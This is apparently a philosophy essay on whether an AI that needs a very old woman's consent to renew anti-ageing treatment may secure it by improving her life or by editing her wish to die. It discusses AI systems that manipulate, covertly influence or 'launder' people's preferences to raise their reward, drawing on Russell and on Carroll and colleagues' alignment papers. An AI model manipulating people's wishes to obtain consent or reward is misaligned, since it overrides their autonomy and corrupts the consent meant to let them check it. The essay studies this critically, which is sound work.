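# Making life better versus editing the desire to die as ways of securing consent to go on living

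## The question and five cases

Improving a person's life and editing their desire to die are two ways of getting someone who wants to die to agree to go on living. Families and doctors have long been able to do the first and, with drugs, a crude version of the second. Whether the two differ in principle becomes a pressing question with artificial intelligence, because a capable AI system might be able to do either at will while also needing the person's agreement before it acts.

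Suppose medicine can stop ageing with a treatment that must be renewed from time to time, and the AI in charge of it may prolong a person's life only with their consent. Ines is very old and in good physical health. Most of the people she knew are dead, and she spends nearly all her time alone. Machines do all the necessary work, so nobody needs her for anything. When her next renewal is due, she declines it and asks to die. The AI can change almost anything about her surroundings, and even about her brain. Which of these changes may it make to get her to consent?

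Her yes matters because permissive consent, as Dougherty (2021) explains in *Consent*, releases other people from duties. A surgeon who would otherwise wrong a patient by cutting into her does not wrong her once she has agreed. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defines valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right. People can say the words or sign the form without waiving anything, and philosophers dispute how informed, free and competent a person must be for her consent to be valid. So Ines could say yes without giving the AI permission. If the AI obtained her agreement in a way that invalidates it, the consent is manufactured, and the AI is no more entitled to go ahead than it was when she refused.

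Ines starts with a desire to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) describes desire as a state of mind that usually involves tendencies to act, feel and think in certain ways. Someone who wants tea tends to make some, finds the thought of it pleasant and keeps coming back to it. Theories differ over which of these tendencies is the desire itself. On the most widely held view, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Rival theories identify desire with pleasure and displeasure, with the thing's appearing good, or with attention that keeps returning to considerations in its favour. Ines's wish has all these features. She refuses the renewal, the prospect of another century weighs on her, and death seems to her the better course.

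"Better" involves a comparison, and psychologists distinguish preferences, which rank alternatives, from desires, which have a single object. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) adopts this distinction, treating a preference as a comparison between desires. Ines prefers dying to the life now on offer. Her preference could shift because that life gets better, or because something alters how she weighs it against dying while both stay the same.

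### Why the question arises for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), asks why an intelligent machine would deliberately modify what people want, and answers, "to make the preferences easier to satisfy." A system rewarded for how well people's situation matches their wants can, without any malice, improve the match by changing either one. Unless its designers specify otherwise, its only basis for choosing between them is which is easier to change.

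Russell's example is the algorithm that picks what people see on social media, which its designers want to maximise clicks. It can do this by showing users what they like, but it can get even more clicks by making users' tastes more predictable. Russell suggests that people with more extreme political views are more predictable in this way. This is contestable as an account of what social media has done to people. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post on the passage, calls the claim bold and surprising and looks for evidence to support it. But the incentive exists whether or not any existing algorithm has acted on it.

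*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well, even if she later begs for fast food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. Keeping Alice on a diet is hard and makes her cross. Soothing her worries about her health is easier, and she ends up eating badly, feeling no guilt and truly satisfied. She even approves of what the assistant did, though the Alice who made the request would have been horrified.

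Ines's case has the same structure with higher stakes, though it depends on what the AI's reward tracks. An AI that aimed only to satisfy the wish she has today would let her die. An AI that aimed to maximise her satisfaction over all her future years would get no reward if she died and a great deal if she lived and was easily contented. If a rule also requires her consent to go on living, her wish to die becomes the one obstacle between the AI and its reward. The rule is meant to let Ines stop the AI, but it also gives the AI a motive to remove that wish.

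Designers cannot easily avoid this problem. Russell's proposal for safe AI begins from the principle that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists among the unsolved problems how to ensure that such machines have no incentive to change those preferences. Nor can designers forbid all influence, because every experience affects what a person wants, and any useful machine will alter people's experiences. Kanwal and Tran (2026) base a research programme on this point in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that since people form their preferences partly through dealing with the technology around them, the task is to govern how AI systems influence that process. Ines's AI influences her if it brings her company, but leaving her alone is also a choice about her wishes if the AI can see that solitude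 is strengthening her wish.

The influence can also be too gradual to look like tampering. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell worries about a machine that gradually molds a person's preferences through subtle changes to the environment, and he compares this to the way culture and propaganda fit people to the existing order. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the result "preference laundering", in which a user absorbs a system's objective through long interaction and then expresses it as their own wish. If the AI's objective is that Ines should live, then after enough laundering she will ask to live, and the AI can correctly say that it is only doing what she asked.

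### Five ways of getting a yes

In each of the following cases, the AI acts to change Ines's mind about wanting to die, and it succeeds. She says that she wants to live, and she means it.

Improvement is the ordinary way of securing consent. The AI introduces her to people whose company she enjoys and finds her work that she is good at and that others want done. It affects her mind only by giving her different things to see, hear and do. After some months she no longer wants to die.

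In Edit, the AI uses an implant to remove Ines's wish to die and changes nothing else. The next morning she wakes in the same quiet rooms with the same empty day ahead of her. Suppose that the implant removes every trace of the wish, so that she no longer finds death attractive. Suppose too that she had always kept some ordinary attachment to living, which the wish to die had outweighed. With the wish gone, that attachment remains, and what she says now expresses it.

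In Ambient, the AI adjusts the light in her rooms and adds a faint scent. Her mood lifts and the wish fades. She is still alone and still has nothing to do, and neither the light nor the scent has given her a new reason to live. The contrast with Edit follows Douglas's pair of prison examples in *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, one with a calming spray and one with calming paint.

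In Dependant, the AI gives Ines a strong reason to live by creating someone who loves her and would be bereft without her. Ines sees this clearly. She goes on living for that person's sake, and she is telling the truth when she says that she wants to live.

In the Treatment case, Ines is slightly different. She has a depression that has dulled her response to good things, so she no longer enjoys company, music or anything else she used to enjoy. A drug lifts the depression, and she enjoys these things again and wants to live.

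The main contrast is between Improvement and Edit. Each of the other three cases tests a view about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Anyone who objects to Edit because it acts on the brain has to explain whether they also object to Treatment, which does the same. Ambient is a problem for anyone who thinks that changing a person's surroundings is always innocent. Dependant is a problem for anyone who would allow any influence that works by giving reasons, since many people will feel that the AI has cornered Ines, even though the reason it gives her is real. The cases don't specify whether Ines knows what the AI is doing or whether she agreed to it beforehand. Those details may matter, and one can vary them.

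### Why the process is the issue

If asked at the end of each of the five cases whether she wanted to live, Ines would give the same answer. So if her answer has authority in one case but not in another, something other than the answer must explain the difference.

*Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* (De Marco, 2021) retells an example of this kind from Alfred Mele's work on free will. Pat was a mediocre father who felt guilty about it and spent years turning himself into a good one. Paul was a mediocre father who was content to be selfish, until a team of scientists implanted much of Pat's system of values in him overnight and erased the values that competed with it. After thinking it over, both men now take out a large loan to send a daughter to college, and both wholeheartedly embrace the values that moved them. They do not differ in any relevant way at the moment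 of decision. Yet Pat seems to act freely and Paul does not, which suggests that the difference lies in their histories. According to one prominent family of views, Paul does not act freely because the scientists bypassed his capacities to assess, endorse and sustain his own values.

That would count against Edit, but it does not quickly settle the rest. As De Marco points out, defenders of these views do not hold that bypassing alone makes an action unfree. Bad digestion or a spike in blood sugar can influence a decision without passing through the person's judgment, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the decision unfree. The size of the change also matters, and losing a wish to die overnight is a large change.

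The five cases also differ in how well Ines's life goes afterwards, and one might think this is what matters, rather than the history of her consent. She has friends in Improvement but an empty room in Edit, and for some people this will be most of what bothers them about Edit. We can remove this difference by supposing that the implant also makes her as content as the friends would have. Anyone who still thinks her consent is worth less after Edit than after Improvement is objecting to how the AI got it, or at least to something other than how she feels.

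### The case for "no difference" and the case against it

The simplest argument that the two routes are equivalent has three premises. First, Ines wants to live after either Improvement or Edit. Second, in both cases the AI set out to produce that wish because it needed her consent. Third, both routes work by changing her brain, since friendship changes a person's mind that way just as an implant does. If the routes don't differ in any other important way, her consent is equally good or equally bad after both, but the argument doesn't establish which. Someone who starts out sure that Improvement is harmless will conclude that Edit is harmless too, while someone who starts out sure that Edit is a violation will begin to suspect that Improvement is one as well.

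The simplest reply is that the two routes differ because Ines had a complaint and only one of them deals with it. Imagine a landlord who needs his tenant to sign a new lease, which she refuses to do because the flat is damp. He can mend the roof, or he can secretly give her a drug that stops her minding the damp. Either way, he gets the signature he wanted from the start, and something happens in her brain before she signs. But few people would conclude that he treats her the same way in both cases. Mending the roof gives her what she was holding out for and lets her make up her own mind about the flat as it now is, whereas drugging her takes away her ability to hold out.

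A defender of equivalence will answer that a capable enough AI could predict Ines's response to new friends as surely as the effect of an implant, so "leaving her mind to respond" would be only a slower way of setting it. Whether that answer works depends on which features of the process matter, and philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests. The first is what her wish to die depended on. Under this test, the AI may change a circumstance, such as loneliness, if she wanted to die only while it lasted. A second test distinguishes influence that reaches her through perception and thought from influence that acts directly on her brain. A third, from formal models of changing preferences, compares her new outlook with the one she would have reached if the AI had never acted. A fourth, reflective endorsement, is whether Ines approves, after thinking about it, of the change or of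 how it came about. The last is whether the change is responsive to reasons, so that she would want to die again if her reasons for living went away.

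## What makes consent to go on living valid

Medical ethics has the most developed account of valid consent, because doctors need permission for things that would otherwise be assault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the usual conditions: a patient must be competent to decide, have adequate information and consent voluntarily. Ines is competent after either Improvement or Edit, since she can follow an explanation of the renewal and weigh it against dying. The AI can also tell her everything about the treatment, including its risks and what the next century will probably be like. So if her consent is less valid after Edit, either she didn't give it voluntarily or the AI should have told her something about how she came to give it.

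Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, whose *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) helped put autonomy at the centre of medical ethics, thought that a list of conditions doesn't explain what consent is. Their later summary, *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden 1995), distinguishes two meanings of the term. One is approval that satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system, whatever those rules are. The other is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. A thoughtful minor can authorise an operation in this sense without being able to give legally effective consent. Authorising also takes more than giving in, so Ines doesn't authorise anything if she says "do what you like" because the AI has asked her forty times.

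Doctors have often overlooked the role of permission in consent. When pollsters asked American physicians in 1982 what informed consent meant to them, only 26 per cent mentioned the patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most thought of it as telling patients things. An AI's consent rule protects Ines only if it requires her authorisation. An AI that thought of consent as most of these physicians did would consider the rule satisfied in all five of her cases, since each time it could explain the renewal and record her yes.

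The AI needs Ines's consent even if it can predict better than she can what will make her happy. The Stanford entry imagines patients who refuse a treatment that a reliable algorithm predicts they would be glad to have had, and Ines may be one of them. If consent existed only to protect people's welfare, a good enough forecast could replace it. But doctors must respect a competent Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a transfusion that would save her life. Philosophers have tried to explain this by self-rule or by ownership of one's body. Both explanations have gaps, but a forecast that someone will be glad doesn't count as her permission under either.

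### What Ines's yes does

When her renewal fell due, Ines refused the treatment and asked to die. Consenting to go on living reverses both decisions, but validly withdrawing the request requires much less than validly authorising the treatment.

Any permission to help Ines die came from her request, and it ends when she withdraws that request. Withdrawing it waives no right, so she doesn't need to be well informed, calm, or even fully competent to do so. According to the Stanford entry, a patient's refusal of an intervention in her body is often binding even when she lacks the capacity or information to give valid consent. If Ines, half asleep and confused about the date, says she has changed her mind about dying, everyone must stop.

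The renewal, on the other hand, is something the AI does to Ines's body. *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) describes a doctor who notices what looks like an early skin cancer on a patient's neck and freezes it off without asking. Even if the treatment is good medicine, the doctor has trespassed on the patient's body, and only consent could have made it an ordinary treatment. Every renewal would likewise be a trespass without Ines's consent. The Stanford entry also suggests that consent must be more robust when an intervention affects someone's life more, and when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and little supervision. Renewal adds decades to Ines's life, and the AI that offers it is rewarded only if she accepts.

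Suppose instead that a single treatment had made Ines permanently young, so that she would live on unless somebody ended her life. Her consent to go on living would then only withdraw a request to die. If the AI edited out her wish to die, she would stay alive, because nobody could act on a request she no longer makes. The AI would have achieved its aim even though it had manufactured her change of mind. So a requirement of valid consent restrains an AI only where it needs permission to act. Where doing nothing keeps the person alive, her wish needs some other protection, such as a direct prohibition on editing.

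### Gaining permission through one's own wrong

Why would Edit make her yes invalid? The most promising argument relies on a familiar moral rule, that nobody can gain a permission by wronging the person who gives it:

- The AI may renew Ines's treatment only with her valid consent.
- It obtained her yes by influencing her decision.
- The influence wronged her.
- If a party obtains consent by wronging the person who gives it, the consent gives that party no permission.
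- So the AI may not renew her treatment.

The rule is least controversial for threats. *Consenting Under Coercion* (Bajaj and Tomlin, 2023) treats it as common ground that coercers may not act on consent they have coerced. *Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty, 2019) uses two cases to challenge the idea that this is because threats overwhelm the will. In one, a customer tells the owner of a struggling club that he will take his business elsewhere, costing the club $1,000, unless she lets him into the VIP area. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost it the same amount. The owner gives in both times and has equally few alternatives, but her consent is valid only in the first case, because he was entitled to threaten a boycott but not to threaten false rumours.

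Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, base an account of contract law on this contrast. They hold that a party that breaks the norms for acquiring consent disqualifies itself from claiming the rights that the consent would have given it. Hard circumstances alone do not disqualify a party. They cite the 2018 American case *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art*, in which people had sold a painting under oppressive conditions to secure their own safety. The court let the sale stand because the buyer had not caused the duress.

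This weakens the case for treating Improvement and Edit as equivalent, which relied on the thought that a capable AI could predict Ines's response to new friends as surely as the effect of an implant. The customer can predict the club owner's surrender equally well in both of Dougherty's cases, but her consent is valid in only one of them. The same reasoning applies to Ines's original refusal. Even if her life is empty, that doesn't void her decision about it, just as having cancer doesn't void a patient's consent to chemotherapy.

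In both Improvement and Edit, the AI needs Ines's consent and gets it by influencing her. The cases differ in whether that influence wronged her. In Edit, if Ines had not agreed to let the implant alter her wishes, the AI violated the same right that the doctor violated by freezing off the mole. In Improvement, introducing her to people violates no right of hers, provided she is free to turn down the invitations.

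A wrong voids consent only if it is the means by which the party got the consent. A secret vitamin injection the week before would be an unauthorised intrusion into Ines's body, but it wouldn't void her consent, because it had nothing to do with her saying yes. So the wrong in Edit must be more than the intrusion. Dougherty requires that the person have a complaint about how the inducement affected her incentives for consenting. Ines has a similar complaint, since the AI removed what was making her refuse. Dougherty's principle covers only penalties for refusing, and Edit imposes none, but extending the principle to Edit seems fair, because a party that deletes someone's ground for refusing controls her decision more completely than one that penalises refusal. Dougherty also lists rival accounts of what makes a coercive penalty illegitimate, including that it infringes a right and that the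 recipient wrongs the person in obtaining her consent. If these also extend beyond threats, Edit fails by either standard.

If Ines had agreed in advance to the removal of her wish to die, there would be no trespass, and the argument would fail. It is an argument against editing people without their permission, and it doesn't settle whether editing is wrong in itself.

### Lies, good intentions and confessions

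The argument also doesn't show that every version of Improvement secures valid consent. Suppose the AI tells Ines that a neighbour longs to see her, when the neighbour has only agreed to drop in, and this lie changes her answer. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, would say that her consent is invalid, provided the AI had reason to think the fact would be decisive for her. They discuss Neil Manson's contrary view that voluntariness comes in degrees and only deception about a strong deal-breaker invalidates consent. On his view, Ines's consent might still be valid if the lie only just changed her answer. Bromwich and Millum reply that the person was still deceived into the decision she made, even if she came close to making it without the lie.

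Good intentions don't make consent obtained by deception valid either. In 1963 researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to see how quickly their weakened bodies would reject them. A physician told most of the patients that it was a skin test for immunity and left out the word "cancer", which the researchers feared would upset them needlessly. In their 2013 paper Bromwich and Millum call this fraudulent disclosure, because the researchers withheld something they had reason to think would affect the patients' decision. This gave the researchers control of that decision, even if they meant well. The same objection applies to an AI that edits Ines out of pity.

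The case is harder if the AI edits Ines and then confesses. She hears the whole story and says she would like the renewal anyway. Dougherty's earlier account, which Bromwich and Millum criticise, explains the harm of deception in terms of what the person meant to allow. People consent only to a limited range of possibilities, and a hidden deal-breaker puts what happens outside that range. By this test, Ines's consent after the edit seems valid, because the AI has removed her deal-breaker.

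Bromwich and Millum look instead at what the party seeking consent did. In one of their examples, taken from Dougherty, Courtney agrees to store Candace's antique skis. Neither woman knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Bromwich and Millum still think Courtney's consent is valid, because Candace knew no more than she did and so wasn't controlling her decision. In Edit, the AI controlled Ines's decision from the start, and a later change in her attitude to that decision doesn't make it any less controlled, though this may not apply to a new decision made in full knowledge. This seems the better account for her case, because it doesn't let the AI make her consent valid by changing what she minds.

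### What follows if her yes is invalid

This conclusion is uncomfortable because edited Ines wants to live, and if the AI may not renew her treatment, she will die as a result of a wrong it did to her. Kiener (2021), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, points out that an act can wrong somebody and still be justified all things considered, as when twisting one person's arm is the only way to save many lives. Renewing Ines's treatment might likewise be the least bad option left, even though it would wrong her again despite her agreement.

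Kiener discusses a woman whom a thug threatens to beat unless she gets a tattoo. The tattooist has no part in the threat and cannot stop it, and he does the tattoo at her request. Kiener argues that her consent is valid because the threat merely motivated it. It would be invalid if the tattooist had obtained it by coercion, whether by making the threat himself, exploiting it to demand something extra, or denying her an easy way out. Kiener applies the same approach to organ donation in *Consent and Living Organ Donation* (2020), arguing that when other people pressure a donor, whether she consents voluntarily depends partly on the role of the surgeon and medical team.

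By analogy, a clinic that had nothing to do with Edit could accept Ines's consent. The analogy is imperfect because the woman in the tattoo parlour still judges her options by her own standards, whereas the AI has altered Ines's. The clinic would also have to be truly independent, since on Kiener's account consent is invalid if the party receiving it collaborated in the coercion. A company therefore could not use one AI to edit its customers and another to collect their consent. If the clinic could easily reverse the edit but didn't offer to, it would be doing something close to denying her an easy way out.

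A rule that wrongful influence voids consent, whoever receives the consent, would avoid these complications but may void too much. Almost everyone's consent to almost anything results partly from imperfect justice, and *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch 2024) warns of accounts on which any such consent risks counting as coerced.

### Whether the aim of getting a yes taints an improvement

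Even an honest version of Improvement can seem suspect, because the AI found Ines friends in order to get her to say yes. Beauchamp and Faden require that influences that "engineer the outcome" not control a person's agreement, and rearranging someone's social life until she consents looks a lot like that kind of influence.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to examine the suspicion by identifying four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can represent this with a causal influence diagram, a graph that links the system's decisions to their effects and to whatever the designers reward. The system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its decisions,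 through that thing, to the reward. In the case of Ines's AI, its actions affect her wish to die, which affects whether she consents to go on living, and her consent leads to the years of satisfaction that earn the AI reward.

A system with an incentive may never act on it, so intent is a separate feature. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as planning around how that behaviour affects its objective. They make no claim about what goes on in its mind. They discuss one possible test, which is to change how the system's actions affect a person and see whether it adapts to keep its influence over her. Covertness is the degree to which she doesn't know how the system is trying to change her. They also cite a definition of harm, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it.

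Improvement and Edit are alike in incentive and intent. Harm does little to distinguish them, because Ines and the AI already disagreed about whether she is better off alive. Covertness depends on what the AI tells her, since it can announce an edit in advance or recruit friends for her in secret. So the four features separate open influence from hidden influence, but they don't separate Improvement from Edit.

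According to Carroll and colleagues, someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't assent is being coerced. By this definition, the AI is persuading Ines if she knows why it is introducing her to people and is happy for it to continue. But Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point out that openness isn't always enough, since a guilt trip can work on someone who sees what is happening. They also argue that an informed decision requires understanding the AI's influence on it. By that standard, the AI should tell Ines that it hopes her new friends will change her mind, because her decision wouldn't be informed if it depended on her not knowing this.

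Carroll and colleagues argue that people can meaningfully consent to being influenced, for instance by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. They therefore object to counting all intentional influence as manipulation, a simpler approach that some researchers propose.

One test of whether the AI cares about Ines's life, or only about her consent, is whether it would go on improving her life if she firmly refused. Her refusal has to be final, because an AI that cared only about getting a yes would carry on for as long as it had hope. Suppose the last date for renewal has passed, nobody can restart the treatment, and Ines has about ten years to live. Nothing the AI does can now get her consent. If it keeps helping her to see her friends and do her work, it probably cared to some extent about how her life went. If it stops, its earlier help was probably a means of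 getting her consent. The test can mislead, because Ines might have asked the AI to leave her alone, or its designers might have required it to continue. The AI's treatment of lonely people who accept every renewal is also evidence. If it finds friends only for those who refuse, it is using friendship to get consent, and it is also giving lonely people a reason to say that they want to die.

If the AI fails the test, is the consent Ines gave earlier invalid? The natural reply is no, because the AI's motives bear on its character and don't affect whether her consent is valid. A tenant who signs a lease is bound by it even if the landlord mended the roof purely to get the signature. Good motives also can't make invalid consent valid. Dougherty imagines someone who knows that he will lose control and smash another person's glasses unless she lets him pinch her, and who warns her out of real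 concern. Her consent to the pinch is invalid even though he isn't trying to manipulate her.

This reply seems right, with one complication. Ines may say yes because she expects to keep her friends, while the AI plans to stop arranging their visits as soon as it has renewed her treatment. On Bromwich and Millum's account, her consent would then be invalid, because the AI has concealed something it has reason to think would change her answer. The AI's motive explains why it had something to conceal, but the concealment itself invalidates her consent. If the AI openly says that the visits will end unless she agrees, it hides nothing, but she would now lose the visits by refusing, which raises the separate problem of threats and offers.

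There is also less reason to trust the AI's report that Ines understood the choice and made it freely, because the AI stands to gain from one particular answer. It would be safer for someone with no stake in her decision to explain the renewal to her and ask whether she wants it.

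## Wishes to die that depend on circumstances

Suppose that before the AI does anything, an outsider with no stake in the decision asks Ines why she refused the renewal. She says that she has nobody to talk to and nothing to do, and that she would want to stay if that changed. Her wish to die is then conditional, meaning that she holds it only as long as a certain circumstance lasts. In Improvement the AI removes the wish by ending that circumstance, whereas in Edit it removes the wish and leaves the circumstance as it was. This is probably the best reason to think that the two routes differ in principle, but it depends on what happens to a desire when its condition fails, and on whether Ines's wish really is conditional.

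### Satisfied, frustrated or cancelled

Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argued in "Desires" (2008) that some desires are neither satisfied nor frustrated, whereas on the usual view a desire is satisfied if the thing desired comes about and frustrated if it doesn't. Richard Chappell's *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about their paper, gives the example of wanting an ice cream later if he still feels like one. If he stops wanting one and never has it, his earlier desire hasn't been frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley call such a desire cancelled, and they compare it to a conditional bet, which is off if the condition isn't met. They conclude that every desire has an object, which is what the person wants, and a condition under which the desire applies. An unconditional desire has a condition that always holds.

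The object of Ines's wish is her death, and its condition is that she is alone with nothing to do. Friends and work don't satisfy the wish, since only her death could do that, but they don't frustrate it either. They cancel it. That gives the following argument:

- Ines wants to die because she is alone and has nothing to do, and only as long as that is so.
- The AI gives her company and work.
- The condition of her wish no longer holds, so the wish lapses on its own terms.
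- So the AI has not overridden anything that Ines cared about.

The AI can't defend Edit in this way, because Edit never gives Ines company or work. The condition of her wish to die still holds when the implant removes the wish. Ines had also always wanted a life with people in it. Improvement satisfies that desire, while Edit leaves it unsatisfied and removes the wish that expressed how much it mattered to her.

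Chappell warns against assuming too readily that a desire has been cancelled. Someone who wants Bob to be happy, but would sacrifice his happiness to prevent a billion deaths, still wants him to be happy. The desire is outweighed, and the person will still regret Bob's unhappiness. Chappell's test is whether not getting what one wanted is in some way bad from one's own point of view. If Ines has new friends but still feels that she has missed something by not dying, her wish has been outweighed rather than cancelled, and the argument above doesn't quite apply to her.

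### Wishes that depend on themselves

A defender of equivalence can appeal to Chappell's desire for ice cream, which is conditional on his still having that desire. Derek Parfit called such desires "implicitly conditional on their own persistence", and Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, discusses the desire to eat as a standard example. If Ines wants to die only if she still wants to when the time comes, then Edit cancels her wish just as Improvement does.

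One can ask Ines whether her wish is like that. Chappell asks his earlier self whether he wants the ice cream even if he no longer feels like it, and the answer is clearly no. On the evening before the edit, someone could ask Ines whether she would still want her life to end if an implant were going to remove the wish overnight. She might well say yes, because she would be just as alone as before, only unable to mind. Her wish would then resemble another of Shaw's examples, a woman's desire to have a David Bowie song at her funeral, which gives her executor some reason to play it even though she no longer has any desires. By contrast, a passing desire to go swimming by moonlight gives nobody a reason to do anything once it has passed.

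If Ines says no, she has no complaint based on her wish to die. But the implant has left her desire for company unmet. Shaw observes that a pill that erases hunger doesn't satisfy it, and cites Wittgenstein's joke at Bertrand Russell's expense. If a desire is for whatever ends it, then a man who wants an apple but loses his appetite when somebody punches him in the stomach wanted the punch. Shaw's explanation is that appetites have a normal way of ending, which biology helps to determine. Nothing comparable determines how a wish to die normally ends. But wanting company is more like an appetite, and it normally ends when a person is with others.

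Not everyone accepts the joke. Schiller, in *Wanting Brought to an End*, holds that a want is satisfied when it ends, and that a desire combines this want with a thought about what would end it. On that account, Edit may satisfy Ines. But then she can be satisfied without getting what she thought she was after, and she didn't get it.

Shaw also rejects McDaniel and Bradley's reason for adding a category of cancelled desires, arguing that their examples use "satisfied" in different senses. The argument for Improvement can succeed even if Shaw is right, because it requires only that Ines's former wish gives nobody a reason to end her life once she has the company she lacked. That seems true whatever we call such a wish.

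### The same ranking with different options

Decision theory makes the contrast more exact by distinguishing derived preferences from fundamental ones. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), imagine offering someone a choice of two lottery tickets. She doesn't care which she gets until she learns that one of them has won. Her preference for that ticket is new, but it derives from a preference for winning that she already had. A preference is fundamental if it doesn't derive from others. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, note that standard theory holds fundamental preferences fixed and lets only derived ones change, as people learn what their actions lead to.

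Suppose Ines ranks living on in company above dying, and dying above living on alone:

company ≻ death ≻ solitude

At first, the renewal would give her more solitude, so she refuses it. After Improvement, it would give her company, so she accepts. Her ranking of company, death and solitude stays the same, and only her derived preference about the renewal changes. After Edit, the renewal would still give her solitude, but she accepts because the implant has moved solitude above death in her ranking. Even if the AI can predict her answer perfectly in both cases, in Improvement it has to bring about a life that she already ranked above dying.

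The line is harder to draw in formal models of AI influence. Carroll and colleagues separate the state of the world from a person's outlook, θ, which they define as anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and emotions. When Ines makes friends, she comes to believe that she has friends and feels happier, so her θ changes too. A rule that allowed the AI to change the world but not θ would therefore forbid both Improvement and Edit. A usable rule would have to treat beliefs about her situation differently from her ranking of possible situations.

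Dietrich and List also complicate the picture, because they want to explain how fundamental preferences change. In their model, people compare alternatives by those properties that are "motivationally salient" to them, meaning the ones they focus on in forming their preferences. If M is the set of salient properties, then

x ≽ y in state M if and only if {P in M that x has} ≥ {P in M that y has}

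where ≽ means "at least as good, in her view, as" and ≥ is the person's way of weighing sets of properties against each other. This weighing stays fixed, and her preferences change when M does. One of their examples is someone who used to choose food for its rich taste and, after suffering from gallstones, cares only whether it is healthy.

Suppose the salient properties for Ines are being alive and being alone. She ranks being alive but not alone first, having neither property (death) second, and having both last, which gives the ranking above. An implant could remove being alone from M, so that she ignores it. A solitary life and a sociable one would then look equally good to her, and both would look better than death. The implant wouldn't change how she weighs properties, so the AI could claim to have respected her deepest values. But Improvement ends her solitude, whereas this edit only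 makes her ignore it.

Circumstances can also change M, as the gallstones did. Among friends, Ines might stop thinking about solitude altogether, and then she would accept a renewal even if it meant being alone again. The improvement would then have changed her fundamental preferences as well as her situation. She might foresee this and turn down invitations, much as the man fighting alcohol addiction in Dietrich and List's example stays out of a bar because he predicts how tempting the wine will seem once he is inside. If the AI then sent the guests to her door, it could no longer claim that it had only improved her options.

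### Reasons to die and reasons to live

Bernard Williams used the word "conditional" for a different distinction in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). Some desires are conditional on being alive. A person can want a good meal or a roof over her head, given that she will be alive, without wanting to go on living. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a life's work, gives her a reason to go on living. Williams took his title from a play about a woman who has used an elixir to remain 42 for some three hundred years. She has run out of categorical desires and lets herself die.

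This shows that losing a wish to die is different from consenting to live. Suppose the AI brings Ines pleasant visitors, and she enjoys them as one enjoys a good meal and no longer wants to die. She may still be indifferent when the renewal comes due. To say yes, she needs something to live for, and the argument from conditional wishes covers only the removal of her reason for dying. If she already ranked a life in company above death, as she told the outsider, then she already had something to live for once she had company. If the AI has to give her something to live for, it is going beyond what her original wish permitted. Bradley and McDaniel have since argued that Williams's categorical desires can be interpreted in many ways, none of which explains what is bad about death. On any of these interpretations, being indifferent to living is still different from consenting to it.

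### When the stated ground is not the cause

So far Ines has been right about why she wants to die. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish what a preference rests on in a person's mind from what justifies it. They assume that the two coincide in a well-functioning mind, and they regard many mismatches as failures of rationality. Suppose Ines blames loneliness, but her low mood comes from an undiagnosed thyroid disorder. The AI helps her make friends, and she still wants to die. By her own account she should now want to live, but the AI can't hold her to that account because it has turned out to be mistaken, or at least incomplete.

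If a doctor treats Ines's thyroid disorder and her wish to die fades, the wish hasn't lapsed on its own terms, because she never made it conditional on her thyroid. A condition has to be something that she would offer as her reason, or would accept as her reason once somebody pointed it out. If every cause of the wish counted as a condition, Edit would pass the test, because the implant removes a pattern of brain activity that her wish depended on.

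People often haven't worked out what their desires are conditional on. Chappell's *Theorizing about Desire* (2008) discusses the philosopher Liz Harman's example of a child who wants to be a fireman when he grows up. The desire looks conditional on his still wanting this as an adult, but Harman thinks it may be unconditional, and that the child hasn't thought it through. Ines may likewise have taken her solitude for granted and never considered whether she would want to die without it. Chappell replies that treating the child's desire as conditional explains why he is no worse off if he grows up to want something else. The same could be said for Ines, but the AI would do better to ask her before it acts than to work out her conditions afterwards, when it has an interest in the answer.

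It should ask carefully, since "loneliness" can mean being alone or feeling lonely. If Ines can't bear the feeling, an implant that removed only the feeling would end the circumstance on which her wish depended, and the wish would lapse. The test therefore allows some ways of acting on the brain, such as a painkiller for someone who wants to die because of pain, or the drug in Treatment if Ines wants to die because she can no longer enjoy anything. It rules out removing the wish while leaving the reason for it in place. Many lonely people would say that their trouble is being alone, and that no longer minding it would make things worse.

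### Mixed grounds

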